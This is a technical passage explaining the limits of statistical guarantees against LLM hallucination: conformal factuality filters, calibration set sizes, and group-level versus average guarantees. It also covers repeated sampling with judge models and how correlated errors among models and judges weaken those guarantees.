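The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring method, but a poor scoring method makes the filter delete more sound statements.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration set, an assumption called exchangeability. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on statements by GPT-4 and applied them to other models' answers. The share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true statements in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false statements to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A vendor that changes its model or attracts a new kind of customer therefore needs to recalibrate on newly labelled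 answers.

### How much the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 without documents. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of error-free answers from less than a third to about 80% and removed roughly half of the statements.

Results for grounded systems at stricter targets are much worse. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested systems that decide for themselves when to search again. They used 60 questions from each of three collections, and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna with a target of 95%:

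| Question set | Statements dropped | Answers left empty | Non-empty answers with full support, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76% | 64% | 81%, 95% |
| Natural Questions | 89% | 83% | 65%, 89% |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 49% | 85%, 96% |

Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the unfiltered system gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported statement. The filtered system gave about 15 fully supported answers, 2 with an unsupported statement, and 83 empty ones. An empty answer contains no unsupported statement, so it counts as a success. The filtered system therefore scored about 98% and met its target, although about one in nine of its non-empty answers contained an unsupported statement.

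In a companion study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) found that the same target removed 69–96% of statements generated by systems with a more fixed search procedure.

The small calibration sets probably made these losses worse. With 30 answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the worst calibration answer sets the threshold. The labels are also less reliable than those in the original study, where people checked the statements. In both later studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled them, so the guarantee covers only what that model labels as supported.

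### The same limit on sample size

Conformal filtering cannot promise a very low error rate from a small sample. The position k cannot be higher than n, because there are only n scores to choose from. This requires:

α ≥ 1 / (n + 1)

An error level of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration answers. With fewer, Rehman and Yeh's formula sets the threshold at infinity, and the filter deletes everything. With exactly 99,999, the threshold is the highest score that any unsupported statement in the set received. One unsupported statement with a very high score could then raise the threshold so far that the filter deletes almost everything. At five minutes per answer, labelling the set would take about 8,300 hours.

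This is a third of the 299,572 clean summaries that the earlier calculation required, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets that the vendor might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. When the threshold is the highest score in the set, the chance that the filtered system's true failure rate exceeds p is at most (1 − p)^n. With 99,999 answers and a p of 1 in 100,000, that chance can be as high as 37%. Lowering it to 5% takes the full 299,572 answers.

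### Why the guarantee is only an average

The guarantee also averages over queries. Suppose nine in ten tenants have a standard lease and the rest have an unusual one. A filter that lets an error through in 5% of answers about standard leases and 55% of answers about unusual ones has an overall error rate of 10%. It meets a 90% target, but a tenant with an unusual lease is more likely than not to get a wrong answer.

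Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the standard filter was less reliable for biographies of obscure people. They developed a version whose guarantee holds for each of several groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics. It keeps fewer statements on subjects where the model is less certain. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual query without strong assumptions about the data.

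The guaranteed level can also vary between answers. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while lowering it to 63% preserved nearly all of it. Varying the level is more honest than promising the same figure for every answer, but few hospitals would want a guarantee as low as 63%.

### Running the model again and asking a judge

In January 2026, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, proposed bounding errors by repetition. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that all N runs are wrong is:

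(1 − p)^N

A model that is right 90% of the time would give five wrong answers in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. This shows that a right answer probably exists among the five, but not which one it is. A judge therefore checks each answer, and the system picks at random from those the judge accepts. If f is the share of answers that are fabrications, S the judge's sensitivity and C its specificity, the chance that the chosen answer is a fabrication is:

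f(1 − S) / [f(1 − S) + (1 − f)C]

The chance of choosing a fabrication does not depend on N, which does not appear in this formula. With 1% fabrications, 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the chance is about 0.1%, whether the model runs ten times or a thousand. More runs only make the judge less likely to reject every output. To lower the chance of choosing a fabrication, Rautenberg and Schippkus ask the judge repeatedly and take a majority vote.

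They tested the method on three tasks in which a small model had to find a particular word in a sentence, such as the sixth. The results matched the formulas, which they took as evidence that independence is a reasonable assumption for simple tasks. It is reasonable for repeated runs on one fixed question, because the model makes a fresh random choice each time. But they simulated the judge with software that knew the right answer and reversed its verdict at random 25% of the time, so the judge's errors were independent by construction.

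### Whether repeated errors are independent

A product's chance of success varies from question to question. Suppose one system has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it answers a question, while another always fails on the same 10% of questions and never on the rest. Both are right 90% of the time. If each system answers a randomly chosen question five times, the chance that all five runs fail is 1 in 100,000 for the first system and 10% for the second.

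Real models fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems shrank much more slowly, because the models had almost no chance of solving a few of them. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all N runs fail is 1/(N + 1). Reaching 1 in 100,000 then takes 99,999 runs per question, compared with 17 if every question has a 50% success rate.

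Larger models do not remove the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its most likely response. As models grew, other errors became much rarer, but these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning made errors less common but more repetitive. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. None of these tests used supplied documents, but the maths failures that clustered on particular numbers suggest systematic errors are common.

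Judges also repeat their mistakes. If a judge is wrong 25% of the time at random, the majority of 17 votes is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if it always misjudges the same quarter of answers, the majority is still wrong 25% of the time.

Using different models as judges helps, but they share some mistakes, as the majority votes on FaithBench showed. Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's consistent errors. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one text followed from another, a task much like checking whether a document supports a statement. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so after adjusting for the design effect, the panel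 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these items, so judges may do better on clear-cut cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on other tasks, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Rerunning a model until its answer passes a check works best when the check cannot miss the error. For example, software can use string matching to find invented quotations, discard any answer that contains one, and run the model again until every quotation matches the source. The string matching guarantees that no invented quotation reaches the user, and the extra runs make it more likely that the user gets an answer.
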